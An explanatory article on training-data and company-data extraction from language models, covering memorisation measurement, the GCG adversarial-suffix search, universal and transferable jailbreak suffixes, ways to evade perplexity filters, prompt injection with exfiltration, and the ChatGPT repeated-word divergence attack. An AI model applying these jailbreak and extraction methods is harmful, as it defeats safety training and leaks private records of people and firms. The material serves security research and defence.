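# Adversarial suffixes and the extraction of training data and company data from language models

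## Where a language model holds data, and how leakage is measured

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train models on very large collections of writing, some of which the models store closely enough to reproduce word for word. Companies also give models their own text, as training material or as documents to consult while answering. A model can output either kind of text to someone who has no right to it.

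An adversarial suffix is one way to extract data from a language model. It is a short string, often gibberish to a human reader, that a computer search finds and an attacker adds to a prompt to make the model do something it otherwise would not. Some hand-written prompts have a similar effect. Other attacks target the documents that a system supplies to its model at the moment of use, and these don't involve memorised text. News reports tend to conflate these attacks. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of where a model holds text and how researchers decide that a text has leaked.

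### Tokens, weights and context

A model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts to make the actual next token in each training text more probable. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, pointed out that the perfect solution to this task would be to memorise the token that follows every opening in the training set. Large models fall well short of that, but they can store individual texts whole even though, on average, they predict unseen text almost as well as their training text. That small average difference had led many people to assume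 that the models leaked nothing.

Pretraining, the first and largest round of training, produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the first half of a software licence, for example, it writes the second half. Developers usually train the base model further to follow instructions, behave as an assistant and refuse some requests. The result is called an aligned model, and ChatGPT uses this kind. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Firms use it to adapt a model to their own correspondence, code or records.

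The weights normally stay fixed while a model answers, but the context window changes from one request to the next. The context window is all the text the model receives for that answer: the question, the earlier conversation, the operator's standing instructions and any documents the software adds. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software searches a document store for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the context window. The model can then use information that was never in its training data, such as a price list.

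### Three places for a company's text

A company's text can therefore sit in the pretraining weights, in fine-tuned weights or in the context window.

How much a model memorises of a text in its pretraining data depends partly on the size of the corpus and on when the text appears in training. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and chats into pretraining data in 1 to 256 copies, and trained models on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For the same number of copies, the models trained on the larger corpus memorised less. When the insertions came only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained them. More of them were extractable when they came only in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run.

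Both results suggest that fine-tuning data is at particular risk, because a fine-tuning set is small and the model is trained on it last, though Wei and colleagues studied only pretraining. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1.4 billion weights for a single pass over a million short sequences, then checked which ones it could complete exactly, excluding any the base model could already complete. The rate was 0.015% for general web text and 4.6% for the emails of Enron, the energy company whose correspondence became public after its collapse. That is a roughly three-hundredfold difference under the same training recipe. They trace memorisation in email largely to duplicated and templated text. Most companies' mail is also full of headers, disclaimers and forwarded messages, so the Enron figure is probably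 the better guide to corporate records, though some of what leaks will be standard text such as disclaimers rather than business information.

Text in the context window can leak even if the model has not memorised it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) told an instruction-following model to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. It repeated both sets at equal rates because it was copying from the prompt. A RAG system can therefore leak a document whether or not the model has trained on it, provided the software puts the document into the context window and the person asking can get the model to copy it. Deleting a file from the document store keeps it out of future answers, but deleting it from a training set does not change a model that has already trained on it.

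### Who is attacking

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights. Anyone who downloads an openly published model has this access, as does an employee or thief with a copy of a company's fine-tuned model. They can compute the exact probability the model assigns to any text. They can also compute gradients, which help in searching for adversarial suffixes because they indicate how a small change to the prompt would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output.

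An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read outputs, though some services also return token probabilities. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues assumed in 2020 that the attacker would have these probabilities. Withholding a model's weights protects it less than one might expect, because a string found on one model sometimes works on another, an effect known as transfer.

An ordinary user of a company's system also has only black-box access, but the software may attach documents to their question that they have no right to read. A fourth kind of attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an assistant will later read while working for someone else. This is called prompt injection, and the attacker never interacts with the system directly. Because the assistant's answer goes to the victim, the attacker also needs a way to have the private data sent to an outsider,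 which is called exfiltration.

### What counts as memorised

Researchers measure what is in the weights in two main ways, and the difference lies in what the tester already has. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, give the example of a training text that reads "My phone number is 555-6789". The tester enters the first four words. If the model's most likely output is the number, the number is discoverably memorised: the true opening of a training text yields its continuation. This is an auditor's test, because it takes a copy of the training data to run it. Extractable memorisation, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, define it, is what an outsider can reach. A text qualifies if an attacker without the training data can construct a prompt that makes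 the model produce it. The definition puts no limit on the kind of prompt, so an adversarial suffix would do, and so would a few random words. (A third approach asks whether a search can find a prompt shorter than the text it yields.)

The best-known early extraction was the 2020 attack on GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, which is tiny by present standards. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from it, some without a prompt and some prompted with a few words of web text. They ranked the samples by signs of memorisation, for instance when GPT-2 gave a passage a high probability but an ordinary compression program could not shrink it much. They then checked 1,800 candidates, first with web searches and then, with OpenAI's help, against the training data. At least 604 were memorised. Of these, 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals,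 and some others contained random strings that occurred in only one training document.

Six hundred texts is a tiny share of 40 gigabytes, and the team called the figure an extremely loose lower bound. Two years later, Carlini, Lee and colleagues tested for discoverable memorisation and found that a model with six billion weights had memorised at least 1% of its training set. Either outsiders could extract only a small part of what a model had memorised, or they were already extracting much more and could not tell. Nasr and colleagues tested this on nine open models whose training data was public. They prompted each with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens and looked the output up in an index of training text. Depending on the model, between 0.16% and 1.4% of the tokens belonged to memorised passages, and the number of distinct passages ranged from several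 hundred thousand to nearly three million. The earlier attacks had worked better than anyone realised, because nobody had been able to check the results at scale. The aligned model behind ChatGPT seemed to leak far less until the same team found a prompt that undid the effect of its alignment.

### Why fifty tokens

A short match between a model's output and indexed text can be a coincidence, so the lookup needs a minimum match length. Nasr and colleagues compared their reference text with news articles written after it was collected. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to a 50-token minimum to be safe. Fifty tokens, about 127 characters or 25 words, is also the usual length in the discoverable test, which uses a 50-token opening followed by a 50-token continuation.

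Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues have since tested the rule with a control group. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from a model's training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended, and gave the model the opening of each. When the continuation was 10 tokens long, it completed 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was due to the text being predictable. At 50 tokens, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and one of the new ones, which turned out to contain training text.

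The 50-token rule sets a standard of evidence and doesn't measure harm. A password or phone number is far shorter than 50 tokens, so a count of 50-token matches will miss it if the model changes the text around it. Exact matching also misses passages that are almost identical to the original. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, show a model completing a passage of *The Great Gatsby* perfectly except for an ellipsis where the book has a full stop. A strict verbatim test counts that as a failure, so researchers increasingly use near-verbatim matches, which allow a few changes.

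### Copies, size and the length of the prompt

Each extra copy of a text leads training to raise the probability of the same sequence of tokens again, and a larger model has more room to store it. A web page in GPT-2's training data that repeated certain links many times made it possible to test both effects. The full-sized model reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest version reproduced none under the same test, including one that occurred 359 times.

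Carlini, Lee and colleagues found stronger evidence for this in a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion weights. On a sample weighted towards repeated text, a model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the passages. A GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on other data, completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for its counterpart in the family, so better guessing does not explain the increase. Borkar and colleagues estimate that in fine-tuning, too, a tenfold increase in model size multiplies the memorisation rate by between 2.5 and 6.8, depending on the data. Removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorisation, but models still memorise some texts after only a few copies.

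Extraction also depends on how much of the text the attacker already has. In the same experiments, the six-billion-weight model completed 33% of the sample when given 50 tokens of the true text and 65% when given 450. Someone who already holds most of a contract is therefore much more likely to extract the rest than someone who knows only that it exists.

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured how often three open base models reproduce training data when nobody is attacking them, by checking the models' output against their full training data. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs contained a training passage of at least 50 tokens. The range rose to 9.0% to 13.6% when the prompt was the actual opening of a training document. With no prompt, one model reached 41%, and the passages it reproduced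 were mostly code and coding exercises. Across the models, the long matches in unprompted text were largely licences, code and other boilerplate. Aligned models may reproduce more or less training data than these base models.

### One attempt or many

Carlini, Lee and colleagues ran their tests with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The same prompt therefore always gives the same output, so each test has a yes-or-no result. Commercial products often sample instead, drawing each token at random according to its probability, and users can repeat a prompt. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures the probability that a text appears at least once in a given number of attempts. If one attempt produces the text with probability *p*, then *n* independent attempts produce it at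 least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose a model produces a certain customer record with probability 0.01 per attempt. The chance that 100 attempts all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of seeing it at least once is about 63%. After 300 attempts, that chance is 95%. A single greedy test could easily miss the same record. Hayes and colleagues show how this happens with a real training text. Greedy decoding matched the text for 36 tokens, then diverged where the true token was only the second most probable, and did not return to the text. Sampling produced the entire continuation with a probability of 16.2%, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average. An attacker who can check card numbers elsewhere can discard the wrong ones. Because extraction can take repeated attempts, a cap on queries provides real but partial protection.

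Anyone with the weights can calculate *p* exactly without sampling. One pass over the opening and the continuation together gives the probability of every token, and multiplying those of the continuation gives *p*. This can reveal memorisation that no black-box attacker would ever see. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later book by the same author as a baseline for how probable unmemorised prose can get. Passages covering 68.5% of the novel scored above that baseline. Some had probabilities near 10⁻²¹, so at a thousand queries a second it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to be reasonably sure of seeing one of them. Within 100,000 queries per passage, the model reproduces 12.3% of the book verbatim. They propose to call a text extractably memorised only if it scores above the unseen-text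 baseline and can be extracted in a realistic number of attempts.

Both percentages apply only when the prompt is the text that precedes the passage in the book. A different prompt gives a different *p*, and an attacker who can search for prompts can use ones that don't appear in the book.

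## The 2023 method for finding adversarial suffixes

Until 2023, automatic searches for harmful prompts mostly failed against aligned models. An attacker targeting an image classifier can change every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction the gradient indicates. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because the attacker can only replace one whole token with another. In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues described greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method that works despite this constraint, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

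GCG was designed to make aligned models answer requests they would normally refuse, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, rather than to extract training data. But it can push a model towards any output the attacker picks, including text from its training data.

### The loss

The attacker leaves the request unchanged and adds a row of placeholder tokens after it. They also choose a target, the text they want the model to output. The attacker doesn't have the full answer to use as a target, so Zou and colleagues used only its opening, a phrase in which the model agrees and restates the request. A model that begins an answer this way usually finishes it. The target restates the request because, if it were only "Sure", the search might settle on a suffix that makes the model ignore the question and tell a joke instead.

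The search needs a number to lower, and this number is the loss. For a prompt *x* (request plus suffix) and a target of *H* tokens, *t*₁ to *t*ₕ, it is

*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*t*₁ … *t*ₕ | *x*)

where *p* is the product of the target tokens' probabilities, the same product that gives the chance of extracting a memorised passage in one attempt. If the model would produce the target with probability 0.01, the loss is 4.6 (using natural logarithms). If the target were certain, the loss would be zero.

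### One step of the search

GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix, 20 tokens long in the original experiments, and repeats four operations:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss at each suffix position. This gives an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how the loss would change if that token stood there.
2. At each position, it shortlists the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates.
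3. It draws 512 swaps at random from the shortlists and runs the model on each one to get the exact loss.
4. It makes the swap with the lowest loss and starts again from the new suffix.

The third operation is necessary because the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of a swap. It describes what would happen if a token could change slightly towards another one, but a real swap replaces the token entirely. The method is "greedy" because it takes the best available swap at each step without planning ahead, and the "coordinates" are the positions in the suffix.

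A toy example shows how the estimates can mislead. Suppose the vocabulary has six tokens, the suffix is "lamp lamp lamp", and the model gives the target a probability of 0.01, so the loss is 4.61. Each of the three positions could hold five other tokens, which makes 15 possible swaps. The search shortlists two per position and tests three of those six at random:

| Swap | Loss predicted from the gradient | Actual probability of the target | Actual loss |
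|---|---|---|---|
| First token becomes "river" | 2.60 | 0.008 | 4.83 |
| Second token becomes "seven" | 3.80 | 0.030 | 3.51 |
| Third token becomes "blue" | 4.10 | 0.015 | 4.20 |

The swap predicted to help most actually lowers the target's probability. The search picks "lamp seven lamp", which triples that probability, and then computes new gradients, because each token's effect depends on its neighbours. After several hundred of these steps, the target can become the model's most likely output.

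### What the search costs

A 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allow 640,000 single-token swaps at each step. Testing them all for 500 steps would take 320 million runs of the model. GCG runs the model 512 times per step, or 256,000 times in total. Both totals are far smaller than the number of possible 20-token suffixes, about 10⁹⁰, so a failed search does not show that no working suffix exists.

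Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, an earlier method that picks one position in advance at each step and tests replacements only there, using the same number of model runs for each. On Vicuna, an open model with seven billion weights, GCG found prompts for 88 of 100 exact harmful strings and AutoPrompt for 25. On Llama 2, a model from Meta with more safety training, GCG found prompts for 57 and AutoPrompt for 3. When any attempt to comply counted as success, GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 harmful requests to Vicuna and AutoPrompt on 95. Making a model produce an exact string is evidently harder than getting it to attempt a harmful request. The exact strings were also short, averaging 16 tokens, whereas the usual test for memorised text requires 50.

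More recent measurements suggest that computing power is not much of an obstacle. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran GCG against a model with four billion weights to hijack an assistant through the content it reads. On one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, the search took about an hour and a half for a single task and about 22 hours for one string to cover 18 training cases. Searches on larger models cost more, but anyone who can rent a chip for a day can run one on a small model.

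Hofer and colleagues also replaced the gradient with random choices of token. On the two groups of tasks they tried, the random version did at least as well, succeeding in about 33% of cases compared with 25% for the gradient version. The method's success therefore seems to come mostly from testing many candidates exactly. This still requires the probability of the target, which most black-box attackers cannot see. The algorithms are also improving, partly through automation. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents with access to more than 30 published methods wrote new ones that reached a tenth of the loss of the best tuned predecessor.

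### Universal suffixes and transfer

Zou and colleagues looked for universal suffixes, which work on many requests, to avoid a new search for each request. They added up the losses for several requests and searched for one suffix that lowered the sum. They began with a single request and added another each time the current suffix succeeded on all the earlier ones, which worked better than starting with the full set. Suffixes built on 25 harmful requests then succeeded on 98% of 100 new ones on Vicuna and 84% on Llama 2.

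The same sum can be taken over several models. Zou and colleagues built two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, and a third on those plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. They then added the suffixes to 388 new requests and sent them to commercial products whose weights they had never seen. In the last column below, a request counts as a success if any of the three suffixes worked, or if a fourth made by joining all three did.

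| Model | Request alone | With the four-model suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Zou and colleagues summarized their results as success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude. In the detailed results, however, the attacks failed on about half the requests to GPT-4, and the 2.1% rate applies only to Claude 2.

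Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes it a partial copy of GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues suspected that this resemblance was a large part of why the suffixes worked against OpenAI's models. They also noticed that transfer improved during the first half of a search and then declined, even as the loss on the source models continued to fall, a sign that the suffix was overfitting to those models. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes a similar effect between requests. Suffixes whose search ended with a high loss worked on 71.3% of other requests, compared with 46.3% for suffixes whose search ended with a low loss.

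### Transfer to newer models

Within a year, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) weakened the claim that the suffixes were universal. The researchers repeated the procedure and tried the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Among the open models, the suffixes had little effect on those trained with preference optimisation, which rewards the better of two answers. On three of these models, requests succeeded no more often with the suffixes than without them. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples were much easier to break. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

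*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compares GCG prompts with plain requests repeated the same number of times. This baseline matters because some models eventually comply with a plain request. With 15 attempts each, GCG prompts succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5, and plain requests succeeded on 56%. The rates were 15% and 7% on GPT-4o, and 2% and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4, where the suffixes did slightly worse than no suffix. In pilot runs on the most advanced commercial models, attacks of all kinds had success rates near zero.

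Searched prompts can still be harmful despite those numbers. Adaptive, another attack that Luo and Han put in the same class as GCG, had a 44% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4, though only 9% on GPT-4o. The most effective prompts came from human-written templates that disguise the request as some other task. With 36 attempts, one of these succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% to Claude Sonnet 4, well above the rates for transferred GCG suffixes on both models.

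Hofer and colleagues tested whether GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, also worked on other models without further searching. On larger Qwen models, 22% to 36% of attempts succeeded. The success rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Some newer variants of GCG have had more success, mostly against older models. The universal suffix in *TAO-Attack* (2026) had an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo but a low one on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. In *SALSA* (2026), suffixes written by a model trained on examples from three open models reached 99% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The main exception to this pattern is *SlotGCG* (2026), which spreads the searched tokens through the prompt and reports effective transfer from Vicuna to a group of models that includes GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On balance, a suffix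 found on an unrelated open model usually works poorly against a recent commercial one.

Transfer within a model family is a particular concern for businesses, because many fine-tune an openly published model on their own records. An outsider can download the original, take as long as needed to find a suffix that works on it, and send that suffix to the firm's version. Hofer and colleagues tested larger models from the same family, not fine-tuned copies, so their figures are only indirect evidence. However, a fine-tuned copy is usually more similar to the original than a model 50 times the size is.

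### Why suffixes work

Chat software wraps a user's message in a template before passing it to the model. In this template, a few special tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The suffix comes directly before these tokens, and the model's answer starts directly after them.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov et al., 2025) traced the effect of GCG suffixes to the last template tokens. A model builds an internal representation of each token by mixing in information from earlier tokens, which is called attention. A GCG suffix supplies an abnormally large share of the information that reaches the last template tokens, so the answer starts from a state that depends more on the suffix than on the request. The suffixes that dominated attention most strongly also worked on the most new requests.

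That correlation alone would not show that the dominance causes the attack to succeed, but Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested this by intervening. When they weakened the effect inside the model, attack success fell by at least half and the model lost little usefulness. When they built the effect into the search, suffixes became up to five times more universal without extra computation. Weakening the effect requires control of the model's internals, so a firm that only buys access to someone else's model cannot do it.

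Another line of work looks at what the suffix changes in those representations. Take the average internal state of a model over many harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. The difference, *v*, is known as the refusal direction: adding it to the model's state makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model answer harmful ones. If *a* is the state after a request and *a*′ the state after the same request with a suffix, then the suffix's push away from refusal is

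push = *a* · *v* − *a*′ · *v*

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four open models. Suffixes transferred better when they pushed the model's activations further from the refusal direction, and they worked more easily on requests that lay less far along that direction without a suffix. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix for one would work on the other. This is consistent with suffixes suppressing refusal in general, almost regardless of the content of the request.

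The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns where in the prompt the suffix acts and the other what it changes. Both are about refusal, but models often fail to output memorised text for other reasons. For example, a model asked about a customer may continue with other, more probable words, and a suffix that switches off refusal would not prevent this.

### Filtering out gibberish

Most GCG suffixes look like random fragments of words and punctuation, so a defender can look for text that no one would naturally write. The standard measure is perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens it is

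perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁ … *xᵢ*₋₁))

A text has a perplexity of 50 if a language model predicts its tokens, on average, only as well as if each were one of 50 equally likely options. In *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025), plain harmful requests had perplexities between about 6 and 320, while most prompts produced with GCG scored above 6,000.

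In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) turned this into a filter within weeks of GCG's publication. It rejects any prompt whose perplexity is higher than that of every plain harmful request in a standard collection. A second version tests each stretch of ten tokens separately, to catch a short burst of noise inside a long, fluent request. Across five open models, both versions caught nearly every GCG prompt, but the first also rejected 6% of harmless instructions and the second 9%. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for rejecting suspicious prompts outright and suggested passing them to further checks. The rates could well be higher in a company whose staff paste in part numbers, log files and code.

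An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss and search for a suffix that is both effective and fluent. GCG was poor at optimizing for both. As the weight on fluency rose, the attack soon worked no better than a plain request. At the highest weight where the attack still had any effect, about 20% of the prompts passed the ten-token version of the filter. Shorter suffixes did somewhat better.

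Other input defences try to break the suffix without recognising it. Jain and colleagues had a second model paraphrase each prompt before it reached Vicuna, which reduced the attack's success from 79% to 5%, the same as with no suffix. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by 10% to 15%. They also tried splitting tokens into smaller pieces, which changed the token sequence found by the search without changing the text. This was less effective, as the attack still worked 52% of the time and Vicuna became slightly more likely to answer harmful requests that had no suffix.

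### Readable suffixes

Several search methods now evade perplexity filters by producing ordinary language from the start. Prompts from AutoDAN, one of the earlier methods, had perplexities between 12 and 270, which is within the normal range, while GCG's exceeded 6,000 in the same test. The suffixes in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) average about three tokens and read as normal phrases, so the filter has no unusual text to detect.

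Fluency helps a suffix less against other defences. In the same experiments, the success rate of COLD-Attack, an older method that writes readable 20-token suffixes, fell to 4% when the defender paraphrased the prompt. It fell to 1% when the defender garbled a few characters in several copies of the prompt and took a majority vote on the answers. The three-token suffixes still worked against both defences, because a short phrase with a plain meaning is hard to damage. In *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), readable suffixes passed the published perplexity filters, but they lost this advantage when a second model judged the meaning of the output.

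Readable attacks are also the ones with some success against recent commercial models. The prompts in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) succeeded on up to 46.7% of requests to GPT-4.1 and 18.7% to GPT-5. In many of the failures, the model had begun to comply before a separate detection system stopped the output. Hofer and colleagues tested a method in which one language model writes and revises prompts for another. On Qwen3-4B, it was about twice as successful as GCG and took less computing time. Its success rate on GPT-5 was nearly 5%, compared with less than 1% for transferred GCG strings.

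Classifiers trained to recognise attacks have consequently gained favour over perplexity filters. Luo and Han tested both against five attacks, three of which relied on readable prompts. The perplexity filter reduced attack success by 19% on average and lowered the quality of normal answers by 9%. PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, reduced attack success by 54% and lowered quality by less than 1%. Combining guards on the input and the output reduced attack success by about 95%.

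This protection may do little to prevent data leaks. These classifiers learn from attempts to obtain harmful content, but a request for the rest of a contract looks harmless, and so does the contract when it appears in the answer. An output filter is unlikely to block confidential information unless the operator has specified what is confidential. A perplexity filter does not depend on the subject of the request, so it would catch a gibberish suffix aimed at company records as readily as one aimed at bomb-making, but it would miss a plainly worded question.

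### What a leakage attack can search for

An attacker after stored text can keep the search procedure and change the goal. Which goal suits them depends on what they already have.

Someone who already has a text can make it the target and search for a prompt that forces the model to output it. An auditor or a copyright holder might do this to test whether the model has memorised the text. Success alone proves little, because the searches in *Claudini* can also push models towards strings of random tokens.

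An attacker who knows only what sort of text they want can aim for a compliant opening, such as a sentence that introduces a named customer's file, and let the model generate the rest. Zou and colleagues used this goal, which requires no copy of the data. It is most useful where the model would otherwise refuse. However, the loss covers only the opening. A model that starts to recite a file it never memorised will probably invent the contents, and the search gives the attacker no way to tell invented text from memorised text.

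An attacker who knows nothing about the data can search without a target, looking for a prompt that makes the model as uncertain as possible about its next token. The attacker hopes the model will then output memorised text.

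## Extraction from production chatbots, from ChatGPT in 2023 to later models

In July 2023, the month GCG appeared, researchers noticed that ChatGPT would output passages of its training data if a user asked it to repeat a single word forever. This is the best-known extraction of training data from a commercial chatbot. It did not use an adversarial suffix, and the researchers found the prompt by hand, without gradients or automated search. Nasr and colleagues published the attack later that year, together with their tests of open models. The main attacks on commercial chatbots since then also work without the model's weights, so an attacker needs only the access that a paying customer has.

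### Why chat training hides memorised text

A chat model replies to a fragment of text instead of continuing it as a base model would, because a template surrounds the user's message. Alignment can also make the model decline to continue. When researchers asked ChatGPT to continue the opening of a passage about the BBC that it had memorised, it answered that the user had not provided complete information.

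The team measured the effect on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They asked it to repeat and continue random five-token snippets, as they had done with the open models, and collected 50 million tokens of output. Only 0.02% of those tokens belonged to a 50-token match with web text, a lower rate than for a small open model with 1.3 billion weights. The rate was 0.85%, about 40 times as high, for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that follows instructions but lacks the conversational training.

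Either the chat model had memorised much less than the instruct model, or its training had made what it had memorised harder to extract. A second test showed that the second explanation was right. The team took the 1,000 longest texts they had by then extracted from ChatGPT and gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of each text. The instruct model completed 75% of them exactly. The chat model completed 3.5%, although it had output all of them in response to a different prompt.

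The standard test for discoverable memorisation missed more than 90% of the texts known to be in the weights. So if a company audits a chatbot by pasting in the first half of its own document, and the chatbot doesn't produce the rest, the company has learned very little about whether the model memorised it.

### The repetition prompt

When the team asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever, it complied for several hundred repetitions and then diverged, abandoning the task and writing unrelated text. Most of this text was nonsense, but a small share came straight from the training data. Other people noticed the odd behaviour in August 2023 and discussed it online but, like the team at first, did not realise that the model was copying training data.

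The attack worked only with words that are a single token. With words of more than one token, ChatGPT either kept repeating the word correctly or declined to continue. The instruct model returns its token probabilities, so the team could measure the change there. After about 250 repetitions of a one-token word, the probability of another repetition dropped rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% after several thousand repetitions. Some words produced over 164 times as much training data as others.

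With this prompt, ChatGPT emitted training data at about 150 times its ordinary rate, and three times the rate of the instruct model under ordinary prompting. The team extracted over 10,000 unique texts for $200 in fees. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an expanded version of the same study, gives the number as 27,171. The longest match, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long, and several hundred others exceeded 1,000. The extracted text included paragraphs from novels, complete poems, the abstract of a *Nature* article and a bitcoin address, a random string that no model could guess.

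OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so the team checked the output against a nine-terabyte reference set, which they merged from four public collections of text, mostly from the web. They built a sorted index of the set, which can be searched like a dictionary. Each comparison halves the range that remains, so about 43 comparisons are enough to find a passage among nine trillion characters. Building the index and running every search in the study took three weeks on one large machine.

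The count is a lower bound, since the index cannot confirm a text that it does not contain. When the team searched Google by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found 150 on the web, whereas the index had identified only 70. They also estimated how much more they could have extracted with a larger budget. The Good–Turing method, a standard tool for such problems, uses the items seen exactly once:

probability that the next match is new ≈ (texts seen exactly once) / (all matches so far)

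More than 93% of the extracted texts had appeared only once, and most of the others only two or three times. By this formula, roughly four out of five further matches would have been new. The team's full calculation gave at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. They thought the true figure was probably in the hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text, but this estimate assumes that ChatGPT follows the same curve as an open model with six billion weights.

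The team searched 15,000 outputs for personal data such as names, birthdays, phone numbers, and email and postal addresses, and looked up each detail in the index. They confirmed memorised personal data in 16.9% of the outputs, including one with a person's email signature and contact information. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal data, 85.8% contained genuine data, so ChatGPT was mostly recalling these details rather than making them up.

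Nasr and colleagues identified the flaw on July 11, 2023, told OpenAI on August 30 and waited 90 days before publishing. The specific attack no longer works, and they could not reproduce it on GPT-4. They later spent $113 attacking Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which diverged in 44% of 3,750 outputs but yielded text from only 23 training documents.

### Why repetition makes a model diverge

The original study suggested a cause. During pretraining, developers join many documents into one long sequence, with a special token between them, and the model learns that the text before this token is irrelevant to the text after it. A long run of identical words may have a similar effect, which would make the model disregard its instructions and start a new document, as a base model does.

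Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, worked out much of the mechanism in open models. The mechanism depends on how a model distributes attention over earlier tokens. Models give the first token of a text far more attention than its content warrants, apparently because attention not needed elsewhere does no harm there. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

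The sink depends on the model first identifying which token comes first. In Llama 2, parts of the first attention layer attend more to other tokens than to the one they are processing. The first token has no predecessors, so it can attend only to itself, which produces a distinctive pattern in its internal representation. One or two neurons in an early layer detect this pattern and greatly enlarge the representation, and later layers then attend heavily to the token.

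A long run of one word leaves the same mark. Suppose that *k* tokens of instructions precede *n* copies of a word, and that no instruction token gets more than *r* times the attention of a single copy. The instructions' share of the attention at the last copy is then at most

*kr* / (*kr* + *n*)

With 20 instruction tokens and equal attention (*r* = 1), the instruction tokens get about 2% of the attention after 1,000 copies. The other 98% goes to the copies. In these models, a token's position affects how much attention it gets but not the value it contributes, so the average over the copies equals the value of one copy. The layer's output is therefore almost the same as if the word stood alone at the start of a text. As a result, the model processes the repeated words as first tokens and creates sinks where there should be none.

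Yona and colleagues tested this by switching off the neurons responsible, which shrank the enlarged representations of both the real first token and the repeated words. The number of repetitions required ranged from 450 in the first Llama model to 4,000 in a version of Llama 3. They also wrote a patch that holds the neuron at its normal value. It stopped the divergence in their examples and changed scores on standard benchmarks by less than two percentage points. Simply blocking repeated words would be a weaker defense, because they found groups of different tokens that activate the same neurons.

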